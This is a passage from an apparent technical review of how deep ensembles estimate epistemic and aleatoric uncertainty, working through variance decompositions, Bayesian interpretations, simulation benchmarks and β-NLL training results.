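The bias $b$ is the gap between the true mean and the prediction averaged over all training sets and seeds, so it is the same in every repetition. The common random error $c$ comes from the particular training set and is the difference between the average prediction over all seeds on that set and the overall average. The individual error $d_m$ is the error that member $m$'s seed adds. Both $c$ and $d_m$ have mean zero, and they are uncorrelated with each other.

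The ensemble mean has the error $\mu_* - f = b + c + \bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average of the individual errors. Subtracting this from the member's error gives

$$\mu_m - \mu_* = d_m - \bar d.$$

The bias and the common error cancel, so the spread depends on the individual errors alone. With the divisor $M-1$, its expected value is exactly the variance of $d_m$. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean contains all three parts:

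$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_*-f)^2\big] = b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{M}.$$

Suppose the networks that predict electricity use are biased by 0.5 kilowatt-hours in a hard frost, and that the common error has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the individual error one of 0.2. The squared bias is then 0.25, the common variance 0.16 and the individual variance 0.04. For five members, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.04/5 = 0.418, while the expected spread is 0.04. Someone who used the spread to estimate the squared error would expect to be off by about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, but the typical error is about 0.65.

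| Members | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected spread (divisor $M-1$) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Expected squared error of the ensemble mean | 0.430 | 0.418 | 0.412 | 0.4104 |

A larger ensemble makes the spread a steadier estimate of 0.04, but it does not bring it any closer to the error.

The spread can also overstate the error of the ensemble mean. If five members had no bias or common error, their mean would have an expected squared error of 0.008, a fifth of the spread. *Position* advises users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This bound holds on average for the squared error of a single member, which is 0.45 in the electricity example, but it can fail for the ensemble mean.

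*Position* attributes bias to an inadequate model class or to training that fails to find the right function within the class, both of which Hüllermeier and Waegeman count as epistemic. *Position* treats the training failure as more important for large networks, because they can represent almost any function. This failure comes from limited data and from regularisation, which is almost unavoidable when data are limited.

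The assumed noise distribution can be wrong too. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, give the example of a car at a fork in the road. Drivers steer left or right, but a model with a normal distribution puts its single peak in between, where nobody should drive. Even if the predicted mean exactly matches the average of what drivers do, the distribution is wrong because it has only one peak. Kato and colleagues also point out that ensemble members normally come from the same model class, so their disagreement doesn't measure any error they all share because of that class.

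### Data variance and procedural variance

The law of total variance, which earlier split the variance of the outcome, also splits the random part of the error. Write $D$ for the training set and $\gamma$ for everything the random seed controls, such as starting weights and data order:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\mu) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\mu \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\mu \mid D)\big]}_{\text{procedural variance}}.$$

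The data variance is the variance of $c$, and the procedural variance is the variance of $d_m$. A deep ensemble holds $D$ fixed and varies only $\gamma$. *Position* shows that the ensemble's spread therefore approaches $\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\mu \mid D)$ as the number of members grows, which does not include the data variance.

The spread of an ensemble can be zero even when the data variance is not. Suppose a model predicts the same electricity use for every evening, and training minimises squared error on 25 evenings whose noise variance is 0.25. The loss has one minimum, at the average of the 25 records, and training reaches it from any starting value, so the spread is zero. Another 25 evenings would have a different average, and the data variance is 0.25/25 = 0.01.

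Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) show in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that averaging the members of a deep ensemble divides the procedural variance by the number of members and leaves the data variance unchanged. They later described the paper as a preliminary draft and some of its assumptions as too restrictive, but this result still holds because it requires only independent seeds.

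Huang and colleagues suggest working on the training procedure if procedural variance dominates and collecting data if data variance does. By that rule, a large spread is primarily a reason to train more members. Users often take it as a sign that more data would help, which may still be true, because seeds tend to matter more where the data constrain the function less.

How much the spread misses depends on the size of the data variance. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the data variance is usually the smaller part. They study classification and measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. For two classes and a large training set, this is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability. The same variance therefore gives about five times as much mutual information when $p$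 is 95% as when it is 50%.

Jain and Bates's estimator uses the bootstrap, which imitates new training sets by randomly reweighting the existing data. They train several networks on each reweighted set and separate the effect of the reweighting from the effect of the random seeds. The seed component has the same form as a deep ensemble's estimate, and they report that it made up most of the total across a variety of tasks. This suggests that the electricity example, where data variance is four times procedural variance, is unusually unfavourable to ensembles.

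Their proof supports less than the experiments do. It shows that the bootstrap estimate approaches the true mutual information if the model class contains the truth and training finds the single best-fitting set of parameters. Under those conditions the random seed would make no difference, so the proof does not support the part that deep ensembles capture. Capturing most of the bootstrap estimate also need not mean capturing most of the error. The bootstrap can only reweight existing data, and in the regression experiments of *Position* even bootstrap ensembles understated the full variance.

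### Counting individual error twice

The error that is missing from the spread may turn up in the variance outputs. If each member fits its variance output to held-out residuals, as in Jordahn and colleagues' remedy, the output already includes that member's own squared error, and adding the spread counts the individual part twice. If the noise variance in the electricity example is 0.50, the variance outputs average 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.95. The usual formula adds the spread to this:

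| | Estimate | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Epistemic | 0.04 | 0.418 |
| Total | 0.99 | 0.918 |

Individual error contributes 0.08 to the total, but it should contribute only 0.04/5 = 0.008, because the prediction is an average over five members. The total is therefore too large by 0.072, which makes a prediction interval only about 4% too wide. A coverage test would hardly detect this, even though the two components are badly wrong.

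*Explainable uncertainty quantifications for deep learning-based molecular property prediction* starts from the related point that the ensemble mean is more accurate than its members, so averaging their variances may overstate the noise. It adds a second round of training that adjusts only the layers behind the variance output and measures errors from the ensemble mean. If that round uses held-out outcomes, the variance output in the electricity example should approach 0.918, which is already the correct total, so adding the spread would still count individual error twice.

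Double counting does not occur in every ensemble. When overfitting makes the variance outputs smaller than the true noise variance, the spread makes up part of the difference.

### Members as draws from a posterior

So far we have treated the true function as fixed and the training set as random. Bayesian statistics instead treats the training set as fixed and represents uncertainty about the function with a probability distribution. It starts with a prior, which describes which functions are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. If the ensemble members were independent draws from the posterior, their spread would estimate the posterior variance, which includes all the uncertainty about the function that remains after seeing the data.

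This is compatible with the cancellation of shared error. Suppose the true function is a draw from the prior. Given the data, the true function and each member are draws from the same posterior, so their average squared distances from the posterior mean are equal. The distance to the truth is the shared error $b + c$, and the distance to a member is its individual error $d_m$. The spread still measures only the individual errors, but it can now estimate the size of the shared error because the two have the same average square. In the electricity example, the members would need an individual variance of about 0.41 instead of 0.04.

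*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) sets out the assumptions under which ordinary training approximates such a posterior. Training commonly adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights $\theta$ to the likelihood loss. Minimising the sum amounts to looking for a peak of the posterior under a normal prior on the weights with variance $1/\lambda$. A large network's posterior has many peaks, and different seeds can lead to different ones. Replacing the posterior with equal point masses at the peaks the members reach gives the formulas of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

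Hoffmann and Elster call this approximation crude because it ignores the width of each peak. They add the width after training, as a normal distribution around the last layer's weights, which leaves the predictions unchanged and increases the epistemic estimate. In a simulation with 200 noisy points and ten networks, the ordinary ensemble's 95% band contained the true curve at fewer than 60% of the test inputs. The widened band contained it everywhere, which is somewhat too cautious. Both figures come from one training set, so they are weak evidence about coverage in general, as Sluijterman and colleagues' straight-line example illustrates.

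The comparison is even harder on real data. On an aquatic toxicity data set with 437 training examples, the widening raised the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance in a five-member ensemble from 0.030 to 0.088, but the total intervals contained 95.4% of outcomes both before and after. The account also gives each peak equal weight, although ordinary training does not ensure that seeds reach peaks in proportion to their posterior probability.

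Another approach, sample-then-optimise, can produce exact posterior draws in linear models. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with a normal prior of variance $\tau^2$ on each weight, and has one noiseless training point with inputs (1, 0) and outcome 3. In the posterior, $w_1$ is 3 and $w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 3 and never changes $w_2$, because $x_2$ is zero at the training point. So if the starting weights are a draw from the prior, the trained weights are a draw from the posterior. At the new input (1, 2), the ensemble members' predictions have variance $4\tau^2$, and at (5, 0) they agree exactly.

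When outcomes are noisy, each member must also train on its own copy of the outcomes with fresh noise added, and its penalty must pull the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, credits this approach to Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) and says it requires drawing the starting weights from the prior and anchoring the training to them. Hoffmann and Elster also cite He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) for a link between deep ensembles and Gaussian processes through the neural tangent kernel. Huang and colleagues explain that, in neural tangent kernel theory, a sufficiently wide network behaves like kernel regression, which is linear in a fixed set of features. This is a reason to expect the linear argument to matter for very wide networks.

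The two Bayesian accounts require different training. Hoffmann and Elster assume a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. In a linear model with fixed noise, such a penalty leaves only one minimum, and every member that trains long enough reaches it. The members then make identical predictions, although the posterior variance is still positive.

### What sets the size of the spread

Practitioners usually choose the scale of the starting weights so that training runs well, with no prior belief in mind. Young works out the consequence for linear regression with more weights than data points and no noise. Gradient descent starts from weights with variance $\alpha^2$, while the true weights come from a prior with variance $\tau^2$. At a new input $x_\star$,

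$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \tau^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2.$$

Here $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the new input perpendicular to all the training inputs, which is the second coordinate in the two-weight example. The spread is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value, so starting weights that are three times too large or too small make it nine times too large or too small.

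Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training points, over starting scales spanning two and a half orders of magnitude. The measured variances had a median relative error of 1.9%. They matched the true posterior variance only where the starting scale equaled the prior scale.

The formula supports Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty, but only for the size of the spread. The factor $\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$ depends on the data and appears in both variances. In this setting, the spread would therefore rank new inputs perfectly by their posterior variance, and one constant would correct its size. This requires a prior with equal variance in all directions of the weights, like the random start. If some true weights tend to be much larger than others, the ranking can also be wrong.

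Young also proves that the spread can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. The theorem concerns predictors that take a whole data set as part of their input and learn, by training across many data sets, what to predict next. If a single best predictor exists and training approaches it, all ensemble members approach it, so their disagreement goes to zero.

An ensemble of well-trained members can miss epistemic uncertainty, as an artificial problem shows. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Labels at input 0 are fair coin flips. A hidden fair coin, flipped once for the whole problem, decides whether labels at input 1 are positive 90% or 10% of the time. All the data come from input 0, and the task is to predict a label at input 1. The best prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit. Knowing the result of the hidden flip would reduce the entropy to 0.325 nats,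 so the other 0.368 nats are epistemic. In an ensemble of posterior draws, about half the members would predict 90% and half 10%, and their disagreement would correctly measure the epistemic part as 0.368 nats. Well-trained members all predict 50%, so all 0.693 nats look aleatoric.

In Young's experiment, ensembles of eight small networks gave an average estimate of epistemic uncertainty of 0.231 nats after very little training and 0.00035 nats after three thousand times as much, while the true value stayed at 0.3681 nats. The networks' shared prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated, so calibration checks would not reveal this underestimate.

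The collapse theorem does not apply directly to an ordinary deep ensemble, which trains on one data set. If that set contains only input 0, the loss does not determine the members' predictions at input 1, so they can disagree because of their different starting weights. Young regards overparameterised linear regression as the closer model for such ensembles, and places practical ones, which use limited training and early stopping, somewhere between the two cases. Both experiments confirm the algebra in the setting it describes, but they do not measure how far a working ensemble is from the truth.

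### When more of the same data does not help

Young also uses the problem with two inputs to argue against defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Labels from input 0 carry no information about the hidden coin, so the epistemic uncertainty at input 1 stays at 0.368 nats however many of them are added. Labels from input 1 reduce it quickly. In a version without noise, where all labels at input 1 are the same, a single label from input 1 removes it.

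A supplier that has only summer records and doesn't know whether a house has electric heating is in a similar position. One cold evening might show how much electricity the house uses in a frost, but another thousand summer evenings would not. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. The user can't tell from a single epistemic number which kind of data to collect.

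The strict result requires that the training source never produces an example from input 1. If one example in a thousand comes from input 1, the uncertainty in the noiseless version falls gradually. On average, 0.90 bits remain after 100 examples, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.01 after 5,000. For a training set fixed at a few hundred examples, this differs little in practice from never seeing input 1.

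More data can even increase the epistemic part. Young gives a case with a hidden bit and an outcome, each an independent fair coin flip. At first, knowing the hidden bit would not help to predict the outcome, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Then a sensor reports whether the two are equal. The outcome is still a fair coin flip to anyone who doesn't know the hidden bit, but knowing the bit would now determine the outcome, so all the uncertainty is epistemic, though the total hasn't changed. In a less contrived regression example with a Gaussian process, going from 2 to 32 training points raised the epistemic term from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

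A defender of the usual definition can answer that "reducible" means reducible by some information, not necessarily by more of the same data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's dictionary example fits that broader reading, and a label from input 1 would count as such information. Young accepts that most practitioners would say this if asked, but he objects to their methods, such as systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the usual source, or tests that require a good estimate to shrink as the data set grows.

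### Epistemic relative to which model

Young treats epistemic uncertainty as a property of the prediction problem, which an ensemble estimates well or badly. A rival view builds on the dependence on modelling choices that Gillis and Trappenberg describe, and holds that the term has no meaning until someone specifies a model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) applies this view even to a coin toss, which becomes partly predictable in a model that includes the coin's physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts the view for many practical sources of uncertainty but sees clear limits to it in fundamental physics, where some randomness is part of the theory itself.

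Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, apply the idea to ensembles and make the label depend on what the user plans to deploy. The five household models from earlier have an average variance of 0.25 and a spread of 0.04. If the supplier will install one of the five at random, the 0.04 measures real uncertainty about which prediction it will use. If it will install the average of all five, that uncertainty is gone. The combined prediction has a variance of 0.29, and the disagreement is part of what would conventionally count as aleatoric.

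Disagreement can also be an advantage. For any set of members and any true value,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-f)^2 = (\mu_*-f)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

The spread, computed with divisor $M$, equals the average squared error of the members minus the squared error of the ensemble mean. In the electricity example with the frost bias, the expected values are 0.032 for the spread, 0.45 for the average member and 0.418 for the ensemble mean. The equality requires no assumptions about priors, starting weights or training data. Alamri and colleagues prove a counterpart for classification, in which disagreement is subtracted in the expression for the ensemble's expected loss.

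The model-relative view helps explain why the same quantity goes by different names, and it gives procedural variance a legitimate meaning for someone who deploys a single network. Even under this view, the ensemble's spread does not measure the error its members share. The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues has a separate term for the distance between the averaged prediction and the truth, whether the user deploys one member or all of them. They note that computing this term generally requires knowing the true distribution.

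## Simulations in which the true noise and the true function are known

An experimenter has to know the true function to measure the error that an ensemble's members share. In the simulations that Sluijterman and colleagues recommend, the true function is known, and the experimenter can draw as many new training sets as computing time allows.

Even in a simulation, only the aleatoric estimate has an obvious target. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses a noisy sine curve with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 where data are dense and 0.25 where they are sparser, and leaves gaps with no data. It scores the variance output directly against those values, but can compare the epistemic estimate only with a map of where the data are sparse. The squared error of the prediction is a poor substitute for an epistemic target because a model can be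 right by luck. For example, a model trained without records of hard frost may predict electricity use during one with zero error, even though it had no grounds for confidence.

### Hard to learn on one side, noisy on the other

The simulation in *Position* has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, and outcomes

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,x^4).$$

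The sine oscillates about seven and a half times between 0 and 0.4 and changes slowly after that. The noise has a standard deviation of $x^2$, which is 0.04 at $x = 0.2$ and 1 at $x = 1$. A correct split would therefore show mainly epistemic uncertainty at small $x$ and mainly aleatoric uncertainty at large $x$.

The test used a deep ensemble of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, and training sets of 50, 100 and 500 points. On the left, the networks smoothed over the oscillations. Their variance outputs there were far above the true noise because the residuals included this misfit. For example, a flat line through a sine wave leaves an average squared residual of about 0.5, while the noise variance at $x = 0.2$ is 0.0016. The networks also made much the same error, so the spread of their predictions stayed low. From the high variance and low spread, a reader would wrongly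 conclude that the left side is noisy and that the networks have learned it well.

More data improved the noise estimate on the right but not on the left, where it was still too high with 500 points. *Position* suggests that the observations there lie roughly symmetrically around the learned mean, so the misfit looks like noise. The same symmetry kept Seitzer and colleagues' network close to a straight line.

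*Position* attributes the misfit to regularisation, but the data are also very sparse where the function is hardest to fit. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4, and about 1% fall below 0.04, where half of the oscillations lie. With 500 training points, about five cover nearly four oscillations, and no method could recover the curve from them without knowing its form in advance. The simulation therefore shows how misfit distorts both estimates, but not how much of the misfit weaker regularisation would have removed.

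### Comparing the spread with fresh training sets

*Position* draws 20 training sets from the same source and trains ten networks with different seeds on each to find out how much of the variance the spread captures. The 200 predictions at an input differ both within and between training sets, so their variance includes the procedural and the data variance. *Position* calls their distribution the reference distribution. Comparing its average with the true function can also measure bias.

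The comparison covers several alternatives to the deep ensemble. The bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random 60% resample of the data. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 and Kendall and Gal later used, runs one network many times with random weights masked out. Deep evidential regression trains one network to output the parameters of a distribution over means and variances. The last three methods in the table approximate the posterior over a network's weights: variational inference fits a simple distribution to it, the Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around one trained solution, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples. The table gives averages over the test inputs:

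| | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Error of the noise estimate, 100 points | Error of the noise estimate, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.239 | 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.334 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.308 | 0.152 |
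| Deep evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.751 | 0.967 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.122 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.800 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 7.870 | 1.936 |

The noise columns are useful only for comparing methods. The standard deviation of the stated noise averages about 0.58 and never exceeds 1, but *Position* reports an average estimate of 0.99 for the deep ensemble with 500 points. An average error of 0.122 is too small to explain that difference, so the columns may be on another scale.

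The deep ensemble's spread was about 17% of the reference variance with 100 points and 31% with 500. It also did not include the bias, which averaged 0.147 with 100 points and 0.100 with 500. The average squared bias was therefore at least 0.022 and 0.010, roughly three times the spread in each case. The reference variance does not include the bias either, and it shrank as the training sets grew, even on the left, where the average prediction was still far from the true curve.

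*Position* attributes the shortfall in variance to the missing data component, and its scatter plots show the spread much closer to the procedural part than to the total. The averages suggest that something else also contributed. In the same plots, the procedural part is larger than the data part at almost every input. If this holds with 100 points, procedural variance should average at least about 0.02, but the spread was only a third of that. Training length is one possible cause, because the reference networks trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data), while the settings for the ensemble list 50, 250 and 500.

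The bootstrap ensemble's spread was slightly smaller than the deep ensemble's, even though its members are trained on different data. *Position* says that every method's estimate falls below the reference, but its table puts all three Bayesian approximations above it with 100 points. With 500 points, the estimates from the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were still at least about 30 times too high. *Position* interprets high Bayesian estimates on small data sets as a failure to learn the function, not as a correct measure of the variance. Poor sampling may also explain the high estimates from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which used a run of 200 samples for a network with about 30,000 weights.

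### A data set large enough to split

Real data normally provide one training set, but a very large data set can be split into many. *Position* divides 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 disjoint subsets of about 12,000. Each record has 14 inputs, and the outcome is the logarithm of the trip's duration. *Position* trains five networks on each subset, and the predictions of all 500 stand in for the reference distribution. The deep ensemble in this comparison also trained on 1% of the data.

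The differences that *Position* reports imply an average reference variance of 0.0129, made up of 0.0096 procedural variance and 0.0033 data variance. The deep ensemble's spread averaged 0.0083, or 64% of the total and 86% of the procedural part, and the bootstrap ensemble's averaged 0.0082. The shortfall is much smaller than in the simulation. The data variance may be an overestimate, because the average of only five networks still contains a fifth of the procedural variance, about 0.002, which, without a correction, appears as a difference between subsets. The result therefore fits Jain and Bates's claim that data variance is usually the smaller part.

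Splitting the data can't replace the missing true function, however. All 500 networks have the same architecture and regularisation, so comparing them doesn't reveal any misfit they share. The noise reference has a similar weakness because it is the average variance output of five networks trained on all the records, so it includes their misfit. The ensemble's average noise estimate was 0.1222 against a reference of 0.1218, but the two differed more in regions where *Position* estimated high bias.

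*Position* bases its advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on these results. It adds that in safety-critical uses people should check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and compare several methods. Treating the estimate as a lower bound suits the deep ensemble, whose spread was too low on average in both tests. It would have misled a user of the Laplace approximation in the sine simulation, where the estimate was far above the sum of the variance and the squared bias.

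### Recovering noise of a known size

In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) tested only the aleatoric estimate, on easier functions. Their first task was a straight line, $y = mx$, with 90,000 training points. In the second, the networks trained on 4,500 simulated galaxy images of 32 by 32 pixels and had to predict the sum of each image's pixel values. In both tasks, the outcomes ranged from 0 to 2.

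The noise in the outcome was normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. In half of the experiments, Nevin and colleagues added it to the outcomes directly. In the other half, they added noise to the inputs and calculated its effect on the outcome by error propagation. For the line, input noise with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ produces outcome noise with standard deviation $|m|\sigma_x$. For the images, the noise in the 1,024 pixels is independent, so the variances add and the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{1024}\,\sigma_x = 32\sigma_x$.

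Nevin and colleagues compared a deep ensemble of ten networks, trained with Seitzer and colleagues' β-NLL loss, with deep evidential regression. The estimates of both methods rose with the true noise in every experiment. An estimate counted as a match if the true value lay within one standard deviation of the estimates across the test set. By this criterion, the deep ensemble matched in 7 of 12 experiments and deep evidential regression in 2. The more a method's estimates vary, the easier this criterion is to meet.

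On the straight line, the ensemble matched the medium and high noise levels and slightly overestimated the lowest. It did worst on images with noisy pixels, especially at the highest noise level.

The reported prediction errors help to explain some of the misses. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was added to the outcomes of the image task, the ensemble's mean squared error on validation data was 0.0006, compared with a noise variance of 0.0001. Most of the error was therefore misfit, and a variance output that matched the residuals would give a standard deviation of about 0.024 instead of 0.01.

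At the highest level of pixel noise, the mean squared error was 0.0047, a typical error of about 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 that Nevin and colleagues treat as the true uncertainty. Error propagation gives the noise in a plain sum of all the pixels, but a network that has learned what the galaxies look like can give less weight to the empty background, so the uncertainty that remains given the noisy image is smaller than 0.1. This experiment is weak evidence against the ensemble because an estimate of 0.07 could be correct and still be scored as wrong.

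### Gaps in the training inputs

An epistemic estimate should rise where there are no training data, which can be tested by leaving a gap in the training inputs. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, sampled inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but left out those from −0.5 to 0.5. The true function was a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve. They varied the size of the training set (15, 50 or 150 points) and the noise (0.05 or 0.2).

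The 95% bands of a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the edges. The Monte Carlo dropout band had about the same width everywhere for all three training set sizes. Increasing the noise to 0.2 widened the band everywhere, but it was still no wider in the gap than elsewhere. In a two-dimensional version with a circular hole in the data, dropout again gave a constant variance, although its predictions inside the hole were far off.

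When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different seeds, the band widened in the gap. The different seeds produced curves that agreed near the data and diverged away from it, whereas masking weights within one network did not produce this pattern. This supports using the spread of an ensemble to find regions without data. It doesn't show whether the spread is the right size there, because the bands were compared mostly by eye.

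*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for both components on a much larger set of problems. They keep the inputs of 13 real data sets, with 4 to 21 variables each, and replace the outcomes. For every problem, they draw a true function from a known prior, add normal noise of known variance, and compute the posterior over functions given the training set. Because they use the same prior to generate the function and to compute the posterior, the posterior represents exactly the uncertainty about the function that remains given the training data, apart from small sampling errors. Young also scored linear ensembles against a posterior.

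The posterior makes it possible to define an epistemic target that doesn't depend on a lucky hit:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)}_{\text{posterior variance}} + \underbrace{\big(\mu_*(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid D]\big)^2}_{\text{squared distance from the posterior mean}}.$$

Suppose the posterior for electricity use in a hard frost has a mean of 3.0 kilowatt-hours and a variance of 0.16, and the ensemble predicts 2.5. The target is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. The first term is uncertainty that anyone with these data would have. The second is the squared difference between the ensemble's prediction and the posterior mean, which is the extra expected error from not making the best use of the data.

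In half of the problems, the training points cover the inputs evenly. The other half have the same number of training points, but none in the fifth of the inputs farthest from the centre of the data. Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods across both halves by the rank correlation of their estimates with the targets. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate agreed better with the posterior variance alone than with the full target, so the methods generally missed the part of the target due to their own misfit.

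The benchmark also shows that a correlation between the two estimates does not prove that the split has failed, because noisy outcomes carry less information about the function and the posterior variance therefore tends to be higher where the noise is higher. For the ensemble of neural networks, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.36. The true correlation was about 0.43 with the posterior variance as the epistemic part, and about 0.26 with the full target. Whether the ensemble mixes the components too much depends on which definition of epistemic uncertainty is used. Rank correlation also does not show whether the estimates have the right size, which can be checked against the reference distribution.

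### How far the results carry over

Most of these simulations have one or two input variables, and those of Wizgall and colleagues have at most 21. The galaxy images have many more, but the function to learn is only a sum. In one dimension, a gap of known width in the training data is easy to see, and data on both sides help the model interpolate across it. When a model has thousands of input variables, a new input can be unusual in ways that no such gap represents.

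The noise in all of these simulations is normal, as the Gaussian likelihood assumes, so none of them tests an outcome whose distribution has two peaks, such as the direction drivers take at Kato and colleagues' fork in the road. Nevin and colleagues point out that their noise was also constant, so their results don't show whether the ensemble can estimate noise that changes with the input.

The networks are small, and their results depend on how strongly the training favours smooth functions. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that a small change in regularisation can make signal look like noise, so the ensemble in *Position* might give quite different numbers with another penalty or training length. The results depend just as much on the choice of function. An experimenter can make the shared error almost as large as desired by choosing oscillations that the networks will smooth over, so the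 17% from the sine simulation is not a correction factor for other problems.

Wizgall and colleagues reduce this dependence by drawing their true functions from three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small neural networks. The methods ranked similarly under all three, with an agreement of 0.93 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.81 for epistemic uncertainty, where 1 means identical rankings. Methods still did better when the true function came from a prior like their own. The neural networks behind the third prior also had only 50 hidden units, which may have made its functions smoother than those of a larger network.

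## Experiments that change how the networks are trained

Most of the simulated ensembles used ordinary likelihood training, in which the variance outputs include misfit and the starting weights partly determine the spread among members. Researchers have changed how a network learns its variance output, changed what makes the members differ, or rescaled both uncertainty estimates after training.

### Weakening the division by the variance

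β-NLL, Seitzer and colleagues' fix for the points that likelihood training leaves badly fitted, multiplies each point's loss by a power of its variance:

$$L_\beta = \lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \rfloor \left( \frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right).$$

The brackets mark a factor that training treats as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking it. The gradient for the mean becomes $-r/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$, which is the ordinary likelihood gradient at β = 0 and the squared-error gradient at β = 1. For two points with the same residual and variance outputs of 1 and 100, the gradient weights are 1 and 0.01 at β = 0, 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.5, and equal at β = 1.

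The extra factor does not change where the gradient for the variance is zero, so the best variance output is still the average squared residual. β-NLL can reduce the misfit in the variance output by improving the mean, but any remaining misfit still counts as noise.

On the sine curve where likelihood training had stalled, β = 0.5 gave good fits over a wide range of network sizes and learning rates, while likelihood training failed at most settings. On another sine curve, with noise that grew along the input, β-NLL learned almost the same variances as likelihood training within the range of the data. Seitzer and colleagues then moved to less artificial tasks. In two of these a network predicts how an object will move, in two it reproduces images, and in the last it estimates depth from photographs:

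| Task | Error, β = 0 | Error, β = 0.5 | Error, β = 1 | Log-likelihood, β = 0 | Log-likelihood, β = 0.5 | Log-likelihood, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | 7.97 | 9.28 | 6.58 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00102 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Images of digits | 0.237 | 0.151 | 0.152 | 2116 | 2220 | 1706 |
| Images of clothing | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.138 | 1940 | 1639 | 1142 |
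| Depth | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.385 | −4.52 | −7.50 | −5.10 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, and a higher log-likelihood is better. β = 0.5 lowered the error on every task, but it also lowered the likelihood on the clothing images and the depth task. With β = 1, the likelihood was below that of ordinary training on four of the five tasks. One likely reason is that the factor $\sigma^{2\beta}$ also weakens the variance gradient wherever the variance is small, and errors in small variances can greatly reduce the likelihood.

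Even β-NLL was somewhat less accurate than a network with no variance output, trained with plain squared error. On 12 standard tabular data sets, squared-error training was statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate method every time. The same was true of β-NLL with β = 0.5 on seven data sets and of likelihood training on five. On the energy efficiency data set, the error was 0.92 with squared-error training, 1.12 with β = 0.5 and 2.25 with likelihood training. On a small yacht data set, β = 0.5 had a larger average error than likelihood training (2.35 against 1.22), though the results varied a lot between runs.

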